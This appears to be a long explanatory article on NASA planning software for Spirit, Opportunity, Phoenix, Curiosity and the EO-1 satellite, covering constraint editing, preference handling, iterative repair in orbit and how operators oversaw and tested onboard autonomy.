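The announcement does not explain how the estimate was made. It also does not define an amount of science, which could mean observations, hours of instrument use or data returned, or say what operators would have done without MAPGEN. They might have used APGEN alone, had more staff or asked for simpler sols. The mission used MAPGEN for both rovers, so it could not compare a rover planned with MAPGEN to one planned without it. The figure is best read as the opinion of people who knew the work well and had used the program for a few months at most.

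It is also unclear which part of MAPGEN would have produced the gain. Operators rarely used "plan all", so its near-optimal plans can't account for much of it. The time operators saved on each edit is a more plausible source. Rajan stresses that they could revise a plan many times without introducing conflicts. Trying more versions before the meeting gives an operator a better chance of fitting in one more picture.

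Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, report that operators were still planning with MAPGEN every day after more than two years, and Barrett and colleagues found it in use in 2009. This long use is some evidence that the program was worth having, but the mission had made it a critical part of its ground system and built other steps around it, so operators could not easily have dropped it. The largest documented saving in planning time came while MAPGEN was already in use, and the skeleton-plan spreadsheet contributed a lot to it.

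## What could operators not tell MAPGEN, and what did the next tools change?

Operators could specify the order of activities, a deadline or a minimum gap between activities, and MAPGEN would produce a plan that met those constraints. Much of what scientists and operators wanted from a plan could not be expressed in those terms. In 2005, while Spirit and Opportunity were still operating, Bresina and colleagues described the shortcomings they had seen. The two most obvious were that MAPGEN gave poor explanations for what it rejected and that users had too little influence over the kind of plan it produced. The developers often couldn't fix problems during the mission because the rules for changing mission software were strict or the fixes required new research.

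### Wishes that were not limits

A scientist might need a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 and prefer it as near noon as possible. The Constraint Editor could record the time window but not the preference, so a reading at 14:30 met the request as well as one at noon. Scientists could also ask for three pictures of the atmosphere at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but they could not specify a preference for the widest possible spacing.

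Operators had two partial remedies. They could place the reading at noon by hand, which made noon its preferred time in the reference schedule. But if a later edit pushed the reading to 13:00, that became the preferred time, and the program lost any record that someone wanted noon. Operators could also narrow the time window to a few minutes around noon and widen it again if no plan was possible. Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and too crude.

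Some preferences concerned the whole plan. For example, the battery charge could not fall below a minimum, but engineers also preferred the rover to end the sol with more than that.

The developers extended the Constraint Editor to let users enter preferences about when an activity starts or ends, or about the gap between two activities. They then had to decide what a planner should do when preferences conflict. Suppose the spectrometer reading, a panorama that is also best near noon, and the atmospheric pictures all need the rover's mast. Each possible timetable gets a score from 0 to 10 for how well it suits each request.

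| Timetable | Reading | Panorama | Atmospheric pictures | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Z | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

Bresina and colleagues list four ways to compare such timetables:

- Utilitarian comparison adds the scores and chooses X, although X is poor for the atmospheric pictures.
- Weakest-link comparison uses only the lowest score. It rules out X but leaves Y and Z tied, even though Y is better for the panorama and no worse for anything else.
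- Pareto comparison rules out a timetable if another is at least as good for every request and better for one. This removes Z and leaves both X and Y.
- Stratified egalitarian comparison chooses Y. It allows well-served requests to lose something so that a badly served one can gain, provided they do not become badly served themselves.

Choosing among these methods is partly a decision about how to treat the scientists who lose out.

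Researchers already had efficient techniques for finding the best timetable under all four methods, given certain assumptions about the preferences. However, these techniques searched only the timetables within a single flexible plan, which already includes the planner's choices about order. If the panorama takes an hour, cannot start before 11:30 and comes first, the reading has to wait until 12:30. Putting the reading first would allow it to start at noon, but changing the times within the existing plan cannot reverse the order. The planner would have to consider preferences when it chose the order.

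Bresina and colleagues intended to study this last problem. They were already building the simpler methods into MAPGEN, either to choose which timetable to display or to calculate the reference schedule. In 2005 this work was still in research and development, and the mission's operators did not have it.

### Drafts, frozen parts and trade-offs

MAPGEN did not let operators create temporary conflicts, as people often do when they rearrange a timetable, because propagation worked only on a consistent plan. For example, an operator swapping a morning observation with an afternoon one might first want to drag the afternoon one into the morning, where the two would overlap, and then move the other. Instead, operators had to find a sequence of valid plans or remove something and put it back later.

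The developers considered two remedies. One would isolate the inconsistent part of a plan so that propagation could continue elsewhere. The other would let users switch constraints and rules off and on again. They designed the second for MAPGEN but never got the chance to build it.

Users also wanted to freeze part of a plan, either a stretch of the sol or a particular set of activities. For example, an operator who had settled the morning's arm work with the rover drivers might want to add an afternoon picture without changing that work. MAPGEN tended to change as little as possible, but the operator could not mark the morning as fixed.

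Operators also could not query MAPGEN about trade-offs. Bresina and colleagues list several questions that operators would have liked to ask. What would they have to remove, in order of priority, to allow a longer drive? If a panorama did not fit, which parts of it would? What would they have to shorten or remove to add another picture?

An operator could look for an answer by removing observations and trying again, but when resources interact, there can be too many combinations to test. With ten observations, there are 45 possible pairs to remove. If each attempt needed the full power and heat calculation, which took five minutes according to Jónsson, the operator could make at most 24 attempts in the two hours available for planning.

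The developers were working on two ways to address freezing and trade-offs, but neither was ready for the mission. They were extending earlier research on "advisable" planners, which accept high-level guidance about how to search. They also proposed showing users several plans that differed in important ways, so that users could see what they would give up with each choice.

### A different diagnosis

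While the MAPGEN team worked on the planner's missing abilities, another group at NASA Ames, specialists in human-computer interaction, studied its users by watching rover operations for 90 days. McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006), in *The design of efficient ground software tools*, present MAPGEN as sound technology that suffered from a lack of attention to its users. They were designing its replacement, so they had a reason to stress the interface. But their diagnosis is compatible with the developers' own list, because an operator who cannot try a rough draft has a problem with both the interface and the planner.

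The replacement was SPIFe, the Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration. It was part of Ensemble, a toolkit that Ames and JPL built so that separate programs could work on the same plan. On Spirit and Opportunity, operators had moved plans between tools by translating files, usually in one direction only, so they could not easily go back if a late change needed a function from an earlier tool. Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Mission operations planning*, confirm that lessons from MAPGEN shaped Ensemble's design.

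*Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes the main change as a move from a planner that enforces rules to one that advises. Users had found it disconcerting when activities jumped around for no apparent reason, even when the jump corrected a real error. They also needed to overrule the planner when the mission relaxed a rule or the planner's model contained a mistake.

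In Ensemble, an operator could put an activity almost anywhere in the plan. The software checked the plan in the background with EUROPA 2, a newer version of MAPGEN's planner, and listed any violations. It did not try to fix them until the operator chose "Fix Violations". EUROPA 2 then calculated new times and removed activities only if it could not repair a conflict any other way. The interface marked every activity that had moved and showed the change, and the operator could undo the whole repair.

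If an operator put measurement B 20 minutes after measurement A when the scientists had asked for at least 30, MAPGEN would not have allowed the placement. Ensemble would leave B where it was and report the short gap. The operator could then move B, request a repair or work on the rest of the plan first.

Ensemble also let operators switch flight rules on and off, a feature the MAPGEN team had designed but not built. It kept constrained moves as an editing aid. Freezing became less of a problem because the planner no longer moved activities unless the operator asked it to. But "Fix Violations" applied to every violation in the plan, so an operator who used it still had to check what else had changed. None of these features recorded preferences, such as a scientist's preference for a reading at noon.

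### What Phoenix used

Phoenix, a stationary lander with a digging arm, reached the northern plains of Mars on 25 May 2008. Its planning tool, the Phoenix Science Interface, combined SPIFe with a JPL program for viewing images and choosing targets. APCore, another JPL program, checked plans.

Aghevli and colleagues say that the Phoenix mission had not originally intended to include EUROPA 2 in its tool. Money and time were short, people thought automated planning was risky, and APCore already did some of the same work. But the developers were building a EUROPA 2 service for Curiosity anyway, and once it existed they could add it to the Phoenix tool at little cost.

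The developers deliberately limited EUROPA 2's role. It had no model of the lander, only each activity's name, start and end, and time constraints with other activities. It could detect that one activity came too soon after another and suggest a repair, but it had no information about which activities needed the arm. APCore handled many of the other checks. The developers also found an unplanned use for EUROPA 2, which could calculate the earliest time each proposed activity on the scientists' "to do" list would fit.

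NASA's *Ensemble Planning Tool Used by Phoenix Science Team* gives one example from the mission. The person combining the science plans added an observation at the robotic arm team's request, positioned it and checked its resource use within seconds. Later, he read a graph of the temperature forecast and chose a final time after the instrument had warmed up and its temperature had settled. He thus applied the preference for a stable temperature himself. NASA calls this a significant improvement over planning at the start of Spirit and Opportunity's mission, but does not compare how long complete plans took.

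Accounts differ on which program Phoenix used for the automatic part of planning. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy (2011), in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, say that Phoenix used EUROPA to fix violations of time constraints. Hazelrig and colleagues at JPL, looking back in 2025, say that it used APGEN's procedural scheduler. Both may be right, because JPL had also connected APGEN to the Phoenix tool, according to the 2006 paper. Neither account records how often operators used either program to move activities.

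### What Curiosity kept and what it left out

Curiosity was supposed to rely on the planner more than Phoenix did. It had more instruments, and its developers had more time. By 2006 Aghevli and colleagues had delivered a prototype that used EUROPA 2 to find and fix flight rule violations and to work out when the rover should be awake.

They had also tried to fix the mismatches that often arose between MAPGEN's model, which a planning expert had written by hand, and the mission's dictionary of activities. For Curiosity, they planned to generate the model automatically from the dictionary. They tested the idea by generating a model of the older rovers and running it on archived plans. The generated model contained redundancies, but EUROPA 2 still responded faster with it than the original EUROPA had with the handwritten one.

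Curiosity's operators received MSLICE (MSL InterfaCE), named after the rover's mission, the Mars Science Laboratory. It included a Plan Advisor, which Hazelrig and colleagues describe as a response to feedback from the earlier rover missions. Aghevli and colleagues explained in 2011 that SPIFe's Plan Advisor collected warnings after each edit and offered a menu of common fixes for simple problems. When a problem needed a longer search, the user could call an outside planning program if the mission had connected one.

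An operator could also waive a violation and record the reason, which the software saved with the plan. Aghevli and colleagues say that operators accepted many violations, sometimes as one-off exceptions but more often because the model or the constraint was wrong. They give no counts, but if they are right, strict enforcement would often have made operators follow a model or constraint they knew was wrong.

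*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) states that Curiosity's mission did not include automated planning for its activity plans. Scripts filled in communication passes, heating and the periods when the computer had to be on. Operators arranged the rest with editing aids that could place activities back to back or snap one to the start or end of another. MSLICE flagged errors when the plan broke a rule in the activity dictionary. It also let operators enter constraints between activities, but Hazelrig and colleagues say that people did this only occasionally, mostly to convey their intent.

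| Tool | What the software moved or added | What it only flagged | What operators arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN | Supporting activities, and any activity that had to move after an edit | Problems found by APGEN's simulation | The choice of observations and, when they wished, approximate times |
| Phoenix Science Interface | Related activities during a constrained move, and repairs on request | Broken time constraints and problems found by APCore | The activities and their times |
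| MSLICE, by 2016 | Communication passes, heating and computer time, through scripts | Broken rules from the activity dictionary | The remaining activities and their times |

Gaines and colleagues do not explain why the mission went without the automated planning that the 2006 prototype had offered. They remark, crediting Bresina and colleagues, that help with mundane tasks is often worth more to operators than a planner that pursues complex goals, but they don't present this as the reason for the decision. Hazelrig and colleagues likewise don't explain why the mission left out an onboard scheduler. The worries about budget and risk on Phoenix can't explain either decision, because Phoenix was a different mission.

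### The cost of a fixed timetable

Curiosity's operators divided a sol into blocks, such as science before a drive, the drive, and pictures afterwards. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes how a master sequence controlled the timing of these blocks. Terrain and light affect how long a drive or a picture takes, so operators added a margin to each block in case its activities ran late. A cleanup after the margin stopped anything still running before the next block began.

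Activities seldom needed the extra time. They took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted, according to the Curiosity studies cited in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020). An activity predicted to take an hour would then take about 43 minutes. If operators had added a ten-minute margin, the rover would be idle for 27 minutes, even before counting the cleanup.

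The rover's computer stayed on for most of that time. Gaines and colleagues found that in single-sol plans, operators predicted an average of 635 minutes of computer time and the rover used about 611, only 4 per cent less. The two percentages measure different things and may not cover exactly the same activities, but they fit the team's conclusion that cautious predictions left the rover idle for long stretches.

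An automatic scheduler on Earth would not have solved this problem by itself. It would have placed activities faster than people did by hand, which Agrawal and colleagues say took a significant amount of time. But it would have used the same cautious predictions, because nobody knows how long a drive will take until it ends. To use the spare minutes, the rover needed a way to start the next block early.

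In a technical report also called *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) estimated how many more hours of work Curiosity could have done with its unused energy and unproductive computer time. They went through three science campaigns sol by sol, using the plans, the team's reports and data from the rover. In the first, the team surveyed Pahrump Hills, an outcrop at the base of Mount Sharp. The second was a 567-metre drive towards higher ground, and the third explored a place where two rock formations meet.

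| Campaign | Sols | Planning shifts in restricted periods | Estimated unused hours | Unused hours per sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 | 7 of 9 | 72 | 3.8 |
| Artist's Drive | 24 | 4 of 20 | 62 | 2.6 |
| Marias Pass | 24 | 4 of 16 | 70 | 2.9 |

Better scheduling could have recovered only some of these hours. Gaines and colleagues identified the wait for people on Earth to see new data as the biggest obstacle. In a restricted period, the rover's afternoon data arrived too late in the Earth day for the team to write new commands by the next Martian morning. The rover then had to spend a sol on work that did not depend on the new data, and usually could not drive. Restricted sols made up 41 per cent of the mission.

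The time available to write and check commands was another limit. When one shift had to cover two sols, the plan used 12 per cent less computer time per sol than a one-sol plan, and three-sol plans used 15 per cent less. In a few cases, the team ran out of time and left a sol nearly empty.

The three campaigns emphasised driving and remote observation, so the results may not hold for drilling or close work with the arm. The study was part of a JPL project to develop more independent rovers, so its authors had an interest in finding unused capacity. But they took their measurements from mission records, and they also interviewed 13 scientists and engineers who worked on Curiosity. The interviewees complained about inaccurate predictions of time and energy and suggested, among other things, letting the rover add activities by itself when it had resources to spare.

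## How did EO-1 change its own plan in orbit?

Software on EO-1 had been adding activities to the satellite's plan for about a decade when Curiosity's staff suggested letting a rover do the same. JPL had developed most of that software for another satellite, Techsat-21, and moved it to EO-1 when Techsat-21's launch became uncertain. EO-1 had finished its main mission by then, so the team could take more risk with it than with a new spacecraft.

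JPL called the project the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that the project's software controlled the satellite experimentally from 2003 and became the primary operations system in November 2004.

### From an image to a command

*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes three layers of control: a planner, a program that carried out the plan, and the satellite's original flight software. The planner also scheduled the image analysis, which could send new requests back to the planner.

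| Software | Task | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Image analysis | Look for events such as lava, floods and melting ice, and request new observations | Just under an hour in one recorded case |
| CASPER | Fit the requested observations into the plan | Tens of minutes |
| SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) | Turn each planned activity into commands, check them and send them | Seconds |
| Original flight software | Control the hardware, with separate fault protection | Faster than SCL |

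The image analysis used data from Hyperion, an instrument that records 220 bands of visible and infrared light. The onboard computer could process only 12 of those bands and about 30 kilometres of an image at least 50 kilometres long. To find volcanic activity, the software counted unusually hot pixels and compared the count with that from an earlier image of the same place.

CASPER passed each activity to SCL when the activity was about to start. SCL ran a script that expanded the activity into commands, and it checked conditions such as the remaining battery energy before sending each one. The flight software received these commands in the same form as commands from Earth, and its fault protection worked independently of CASPER and SCL.

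CASPER took tens of minutes to revise a plan, so it couldn't respond in time when a command failed. SCL could react within seconds, while CASPER worked out how a change would affect the plan for the hours ahead.

### Repairing a plan one conflict at a time

CASPER's planning engine came from ASPEN (Automated Scheduling and Planning Environment), a JPL planner that runs on the ground. Both programs used a method called iterative repair, which Rabideau, Knight and colleagues explain in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*.

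ASPEN gives every activity a definite start time, whereas MAPGEN's planner kept a range of possible times. This lets ASPEN quickly add up how much power or memory the plan uses at any moment. ASPEN can also hold a plan that breaks constraints, recording each violation as a conflict, together with the activities involved and the changes that might remove it.

For example, activity A might have to end between 10 seconds and one minute before activity B starts. If A ends at 12:00:00 and B starts at 12:02:00, ASPEN records a conflict and calculates that B would have to start between 12:00:10 and 12:01:00. It can then move B into that range or move A instead.

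ASPEN also counts unfinished work as a conflict, such as an activity not yet broken down into smaller steps or a setting without a value. It can therefore treat a bare list of requests as a plan with many conflicts, and build a plan with the same method it uses to repair one.

*Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, illustrates the method with a shortage of memory on EO-1's data recorder. The recorder could hold about nine high-resolution images, according to Rabideau and colleagues' report on EO-1's operations. A plan to take ten such images before the satellite next sent its data to Earth and erased them would exceed that capacity.

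1. The planner lists the conflicts and selects one. In this case, the tenth image needs memory that the recorder does not have.
2. It selects a type of repair. It could add an activity that frees memory, delete an image or move an image.
3. It selects the details. If it has decided to move an image, it chooses which one and picks a new start time after the recorder has been emptied.
4. It makes the change and recalculates the plan. The images now fit in memory, but the one that moved may overlap with another activity.
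5. It starts again with the new list of conflicts, and stops when none are left or its time runs out.

At every step, the planner's choices were guided by rules of thumb that engineers could set for each mission. A rule might set which conflicts the planner worked on first, or which activities it avoided deleting because the scientists wanted them most.

The planner kept no record of earlier attempts, so it could try the same unhelpful change twice or miss a combination that would have worked. Rabideau, Knight and colleagues accepted this because keeping records would have slowed the search, leaving time for fewer changes. If the planner ran out of time, the requests could therefore still have been compatible.

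They also saw an advantage for people who edit plans, because iterative repair can start from any plan, including one just changed by hand. Operators can therefore create the temporary overlaps that MAPGEN did not allow. ASPEN records each one as a conflict, which the operator can fix or leave to the planner. Repairing the edited plan should also take less time than building a new one. These arguments are based on ASPEN's design, so they don't show that operators found it easier to use than MAPGEN.

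### Planning while the plan is running

EO-1's onboard planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), had to repair a plan while the satellite was carrying it out. An earlier onboard planner, which flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, worked in batches and took about four hours to produce a three-day plan. If something unexpected happened, the spacecraft might have to wait a long time for a new plan.

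CASPER kept one plan and revised it continually. According to a 2002 summary in Tech Briefs, a NASA technology magazine, it updates the plan with any changes in the goals or the spacecraft's state, works out how they affect the rest of the plan, and repairs any conflicts that result. For instance, if an image takes up more of the recorder than expected, CASPER corrects its estimate of free memory and checks whether later images still fit.

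The spacecraft keeps following the old plan while CASPER repairs it, even if that plan has a flaw, so CASPER could change an activity just as it begins. Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000), in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, dealt with this by locking every activity due to start within a short period, typically several seconds. CASPER could also leave a detailed conflict alone if it was far in the future, since the plan would probably change again before then.

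The EO-1 team had hoped CASPER would replan within seconds or tens of seconds, but on the satellite's slow computer it took tens of minutes. A conflict in the next few minutes of the plan could therefore occur before CASPER had repaired it, which made the faster layers below CASPER more important.

### Lava at Etna and Erebus

The team usually illustrates the whole system with Mount Etna, the Sicilian volcano. Operators send the satellite a list of targets that includes Etna. CASPER plans an image, SCL carries out the plan, and Hyperion takes the image. If the image analysis finds no activity, the satellite doesn't send the image to Earth. If it finds fresh lava, it gives CASPER a new goal to photograph Etna again.

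At first, this goal is a single activity. CASPER finds the next time the satellite passes over Etna and expands the goal into the activities the image requires, such as turning the satellite, preparing the instrument and taking calibration images. Tran and colleagues count more than 78 activities in one observation. Any of them may conflict with something already in the plan, and CASPER repairs these conflicts one by one.

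The Etna scenario does not include a conflict with another observation. EO-1 faced one on 7 May 2004, after it photographed Mount Erebus in Antarctica. Chien and colleagues give the times in their account of the lessons from EO-1.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | EO-1 photographs Erebus |
| 13:50 to 14:18 | The software copies part of the image into working memory |
| 14:18 to 14:47 | Image analysis detects increased heat |
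| 14:47 to 15:03 | CASPER schedules a second image, displacing an observation of the volcano Stromboli |
| 15:58 | EO-1 sends a summary of the detection to Earth at its first contact |
| 20:10 | EO-1 photographs Erebus again |

CASPER took 16 minutes to change the plan and finished almost an hour before anyone on Earth could learn of the eruption. No operator approved dropping the Stromboli image. Scientists had set priorities for different targets and events beforehand, and CASPER used them to choose between the two volcanoes.

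The second image came six and a half hours after the first. Chien and colleagues estimate that the ordinary process would have taken 12 to 26 days, because data took one or two weeks to reach scientists and operators planned observations 5 to 12 days ahead. They acknowledge that people could speed up the process for an important target, although this took considerable effort.

### What the computer could hold

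EO-1 had two identical processors, each of which ran about 8 million instructions per second (8 MIPS). The experiment could use about half the capacity of the one that managed the data recorder. CASPER, SCL and the image analysis shared these 4 MIPS, while a desktop computer at the time ran at 2,000 to 3,000.

EO-1 could receive only about 300 kilobytes a day, so sending the full 9-megabyte software package would have taken 30 days. The team compressed it to 1.5 megabytes, which took about five days to send.

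CASPER had originally been a 12-megabyte program. Tran and colleagues describe how developers reduced it to 5 megabytes, partly by rewriting standard code in a more compact but slower form. They had done much of this work for an even smaller satellite. They also removed several features:

- the methods of search that could go back and reconsider earlier choices, since iterative repair did not need them
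- the connection to a graphical display, which had no use in orbit
- general rules of thumb and tools for modelling complicated resources that EO-1's plans did not require
- the ability to improve a valid plan according to preferences

MAPGEN's operators had wanted a planner that handled preferences, and ASPEN could already do so to some extent. The EO-1 team gave this up in flight for a simpler scheme, in which CASPER could delete an observation to resolve a conflict and later try to put it back if there was room. Chien and colleagues say this needed less computing and made the planner's behaviour more predictable.

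CASPER also had too little memory to plan a full week in detail. A week of operations included about 100 observations, which expanded into some 7,800 activities. Representing them all in detail would have taken 224 megabytes of working memory, and CASPER had 32. It therefore planned only about six hours ahead in detail, treated later observations as simple blocks, and deleted past activities from its records.

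At this simpler level, CASPER could apply rules such as a limit of one observation per orbit, but it could not check all the ways the commands for two observations might interfere with each other. Some conflicts would therefore have appeared only when the observations were a few hours away.

The developers also simplified the model of the satellite. According to *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006), the model contained only a handful of resources so that CASPER could finish a plan in tens of minutes.

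EO-1 turned by spinning reaction wheels, and the right commands depended on where it was pointing and how fast the wheels were already spinning. The program that calculated these commands ran only on the ground. Without a workaround, if CASPER replaced one image with another, the commands for the following image might have been wrong.

The team avoided this by having EO-1 point straight down and stop its wheels after each image. Every turn then started from the same position, so the commands from the ground remained correct in any order. The drawback was that the satellite spent time returning to this position even when it could have turned directly to its next target.

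### What ASPEN planned on the ground

Before the experiment, a representative of the US Geological Survey chose the week's images by hand from a list of requests. A mission planner then added the turns and wheel commands and resolved the conflicts. In early 2004, Rabideau and colleagues described automatic planning on the ground as a proposal the team had not yet demonstrated.

By 2006, EO-1 was routinely changing its own plan in orbit. Sherwood and colleagues report that people still set the priorities, but ASPEN selected the images and scheduled the turns, the wheel commands and the transmissions to Earth. Operators then sent the satellite a list of goals instead of a finished command sequence, and CASPER filled in the details on board. They could send a week of goals at once, but had to correct the times and pointing as predictions of the orbit improved.

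The ground plan was not always final. ASPEN could accept a request that CASPER later found impossible, because CASPER had more recent information about the satellite or had added an observation of its own.

This first version, R4, automated the mission's existing practices because changing them would have added risk and cost. It managed about 100 images a week, the same as people had achieved without it. R5 followed in 2009. *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2010) explains that the team wanted to make late changes easier and to take more images.

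R5 let EO-1 take up to four images in a row before returning to its resting position. ASPEN could not work out the necessary turns itself, so another program checked possible groups of images first. That program might find no way to take image B and then image C, but succeed with A, B and C in that order, so deleting A from a group that worked could leave a pair the program had rejected.

ASPEN then built the week's schedule from the approved groups, beginning with those that contained only high-priority images. Suppose images A, B and C have priorities of 900, 600 and 300. ASPEN schedules A first, then tries to replace it with the group of A and B, and then with the group of all three. If adding C would overheat the instrument, ASPEN goes back to A and B. A high-priority image always took precedence over any number of lower-priority ones.

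This method tested each addition, reversed it if it caused a conflict, and ran a round of repair only at the end. Onboard, CASPER continued to use iterative repair. *Challenges in Representing and reasoning with spacecraft operations constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2009) describes its task as making a few changes to the ground schedule within the next eight hours. If two groups of images conflicted, CASPER compared the most important image in each and deleted the group with the lower priority. It compared the second most important images only if the first were equal. For example, it would keep a group with priorities of 900 and 200 over one with 850 and 840.

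To measure the improvement, the team ran both versions on the requests for four weeks in spring 2009. They also calculated an upper limit by finding the best schedule without the heat and turning constraints. In the last column's score, an image counts ten times as much as one at the next lower priority.

| Method | Images per week | Priority score |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | 130 | 1,233 |
| R5 | 217 | 1,243 |
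| Upper limit | 243 | 1,286 |

In a test, R5 scheduled 67 per cent more images than R4. No valid schedule with the same transmissions to Earth could have held many more images than R5's. The test left out calibration and other engineering work, which people had to enter. In operations, R4 scheduled 91 to 115 images a week in January 2009, and R5 scheduled 146 to 187 a week in September.

The priority score rose by less than 1 per cent, so nearly all the extra images were ones that scientists had ranked lower. Chien and colleagues attribute this to the operations team, who avoided submitting several high-priority requests if they expected them to conflict. The team was still choosing requests this way even though R5 could take up to four images in a row.

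## How did EO-1 operators keep control of a satellite that replanned itself?

On 7 May 2004, CASPER replaced EO-1's image of Stromboli with a second one of Mount Erebus. According to NASA's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, that day's test plan listed both volcanoes as possible follow-up targets, so the software was choosing between two images that people had already accepted.

EO-1's operators kept control mainly by making decisions in advance. They set the satellite's goals and priorities and checked the model CASPER used for planning, but they no longer approved every final timetable.

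### From commands to goals

Before the experiment, EO-1's operators knew each day's commands and their times in advance. They prepared the detailed commands a day at a time, as late as they reasonably could, to use the best prediction of the orbit.

| Step | Before | With ASPEN and CASPER |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A Geological Survey representative picked images, and a weekly meeting checked them | People set priorities and ASPEN picked images; image analysis in orbit could request a follow-up |
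| Writing commands | A mission planner resolved conflicts, and ground software produced the command sequence | Operators sent goals, and CASPER and SCL produced the commands in orbit |
| Review before transmission | The week's images and the day's schedule | The goals, and a trial run of them on the ground |
| Changes after transmission | Possible, but rarely worth the risk | New goals, direct commands, or switching the software off |

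The trial run used a testbed, a copy of the satellite's computer with simulated instruments. The run showed operators a timetable that CASPER might produce, but events in orbit could lead to a different one.

People on the ground still did some work that CASPER could not. For example, Sherwood and colleagues report that when EO-1 needed to adjust its orbit, ASPEN only reserved the time, and flight engineers wrote the exact commands.

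Operators also had to load any follow-up image before the analysis that might trigger it. If the follow-up did not fit the schedule, they kept the original image but cancelled the analysis. Scientists would have liked broader instructions, such as photographing a flood on the next five passes or until it was over. This was difficult because a prediction made two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, and taking an image usually lasted only eight seconds. Staff would also have had to book radio contacts around images that EO-1 might never take.

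However, late changes became easier. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that it became common for scientists to request changes two days ahead. Operators had previously made such late changes for only a few events.

### Checking the model and the commands

An error in CASPER's model could affect every plan CASPER made, so people who knew the satellite reviewed the model. Tran, Chien and colleagues describe in *Safe Agents in Space* how developers took limits from EO-1's operating documents. Hyperion, for instance, could stay on for only 19 minutes before it risked overheating.

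The developers then had CASPER plan observations that EO-1 had already made, and compared its commands with the ones operators had sent. If two commands came in a different order, CASPER's model might lack a constraint. Staff responsible for navigation, instruments and general operations checked these comparisons, and a group with a similar range of experience separately reviewed the model.

Experts on each part of the satellite also listed ways the software might damage it. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard at each of four levels and built every one that took reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues give two examples.

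| Level | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' procedures | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan the two commands together, within the time limit | Plan turns only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and switch it off if necessary | Block a turn if the covers are open |
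| Original flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the satellite into a safe state |

The original flight software would reject a dangerous command from any source, including an operator. If a command sequence pointed the instruments at the sun, the software would abort the turn. If a sequence used too much power, the software would shut down the instruments and turn the satellite to collect more sunlight. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this protection was not foolproof, so they tried to avoid needing it.

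Operators could also switch the new software off. All its commands passed through a program called the flight software bridge, which operators could use to block them, shut down one component, or shut down the whole package. Operators also had a procedure for restarting the original software on the recorder's processor. CASPER ran on that processor, and a separate one controlled the satellite, so a crash would normally mean losing images but not control of EO-1.

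However, operators could use these controls only during radio contacts. EO-1 had five to eight contacts a day, each lasting about ten minutes. For the other 22-plus hours, the satellite depended on its automatic safeguards.

Those safeguards overlapped less than the team had intended. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues report in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that SCL's first model contained many more safety constraints. Checking them on the slow processor delayed urgent commands, so instruments started late and stayed on too long. The team simplified the model and, according to NASA's report, removed several checks on time-critical commands. SCL then sent those commands much as the original flight software would have, without first confirming that the satellite was ready.

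### Testing and handing over

*Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes the team's validation methods as informal. Informal validation usually means reviewing and testing software rather than proving mathematically that it is correct.

The team could test only a tiny share of the situations CASPER might face. It identified 38 quantities that could vary, such as whether an instrument's cover was open or how long a target stayed in view. Even with just two possible values for each, there are about 275 billion combinations. A test took two hours, so a single testbed would have needed more than 60 million years to run them all. The team instead designed three sets of tests, each covering seven simulated days of operations:

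- Baseline tests started from normal conditions and changed one quantity at a time, trying five values from the lowest to the highest. This took about 150 tests. Covering every pair of quantities would have taken 17,575, so the team planned to select fewer than 100 of those.
- Stochastic tests chose values at random, mostly close to the expected ones, to represent the small variations of ordinary operations.
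- Environmental tests changed conditions while a plan was running. Some changes had no connection with any command, as when a part fails.

NASA's report says the team had time for about 2,400 of these tests, but it doesn't say how many the team ran or how many the software passed. Most ran on ordinary workstations, which could test the model but not the timing of commands. The testbeds also lacked real instruments and a real data recorder. For later versions of the software, the team tested mainly what it had changed, because Chien and colleagues found that exhaustive testing took months and revealed little.

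Partly because the testbeds were so limited, the team also tested each part of the software in orbit before giving it more control.

| Date | Step in orbit |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Software looks for clouds in an image |
| May 2003 | SCL sends simple commands while operators watch |
| July 2003 | The original flight software carries out commands that the new software generated on the ground |
| October 2003 | CASPER and SCL open and close Hyperion's covers and calibrate it |
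| January 2004 | CASPER plans complete images and sends them to Earth |
| March to May 2004 | Image analysis triggers further images |
| November 2004 | The software becomes the primary operations system |

Taking an image and sending it to Earth took several hours, far longer than a contact with the ground. Rabideau and colleagues explain that operators at first watched the satellite collect the data, and later let EO-1 run the whole sequence while out of contact.

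The team was also careful about letting the software discard images. When they tested cloud detection, they replaced the command to delete a cloudy image with a dummy activity, so EO-1 still sent the image to Earth and people could check whether the software had been right to reject it.

### What went wrong in orbit

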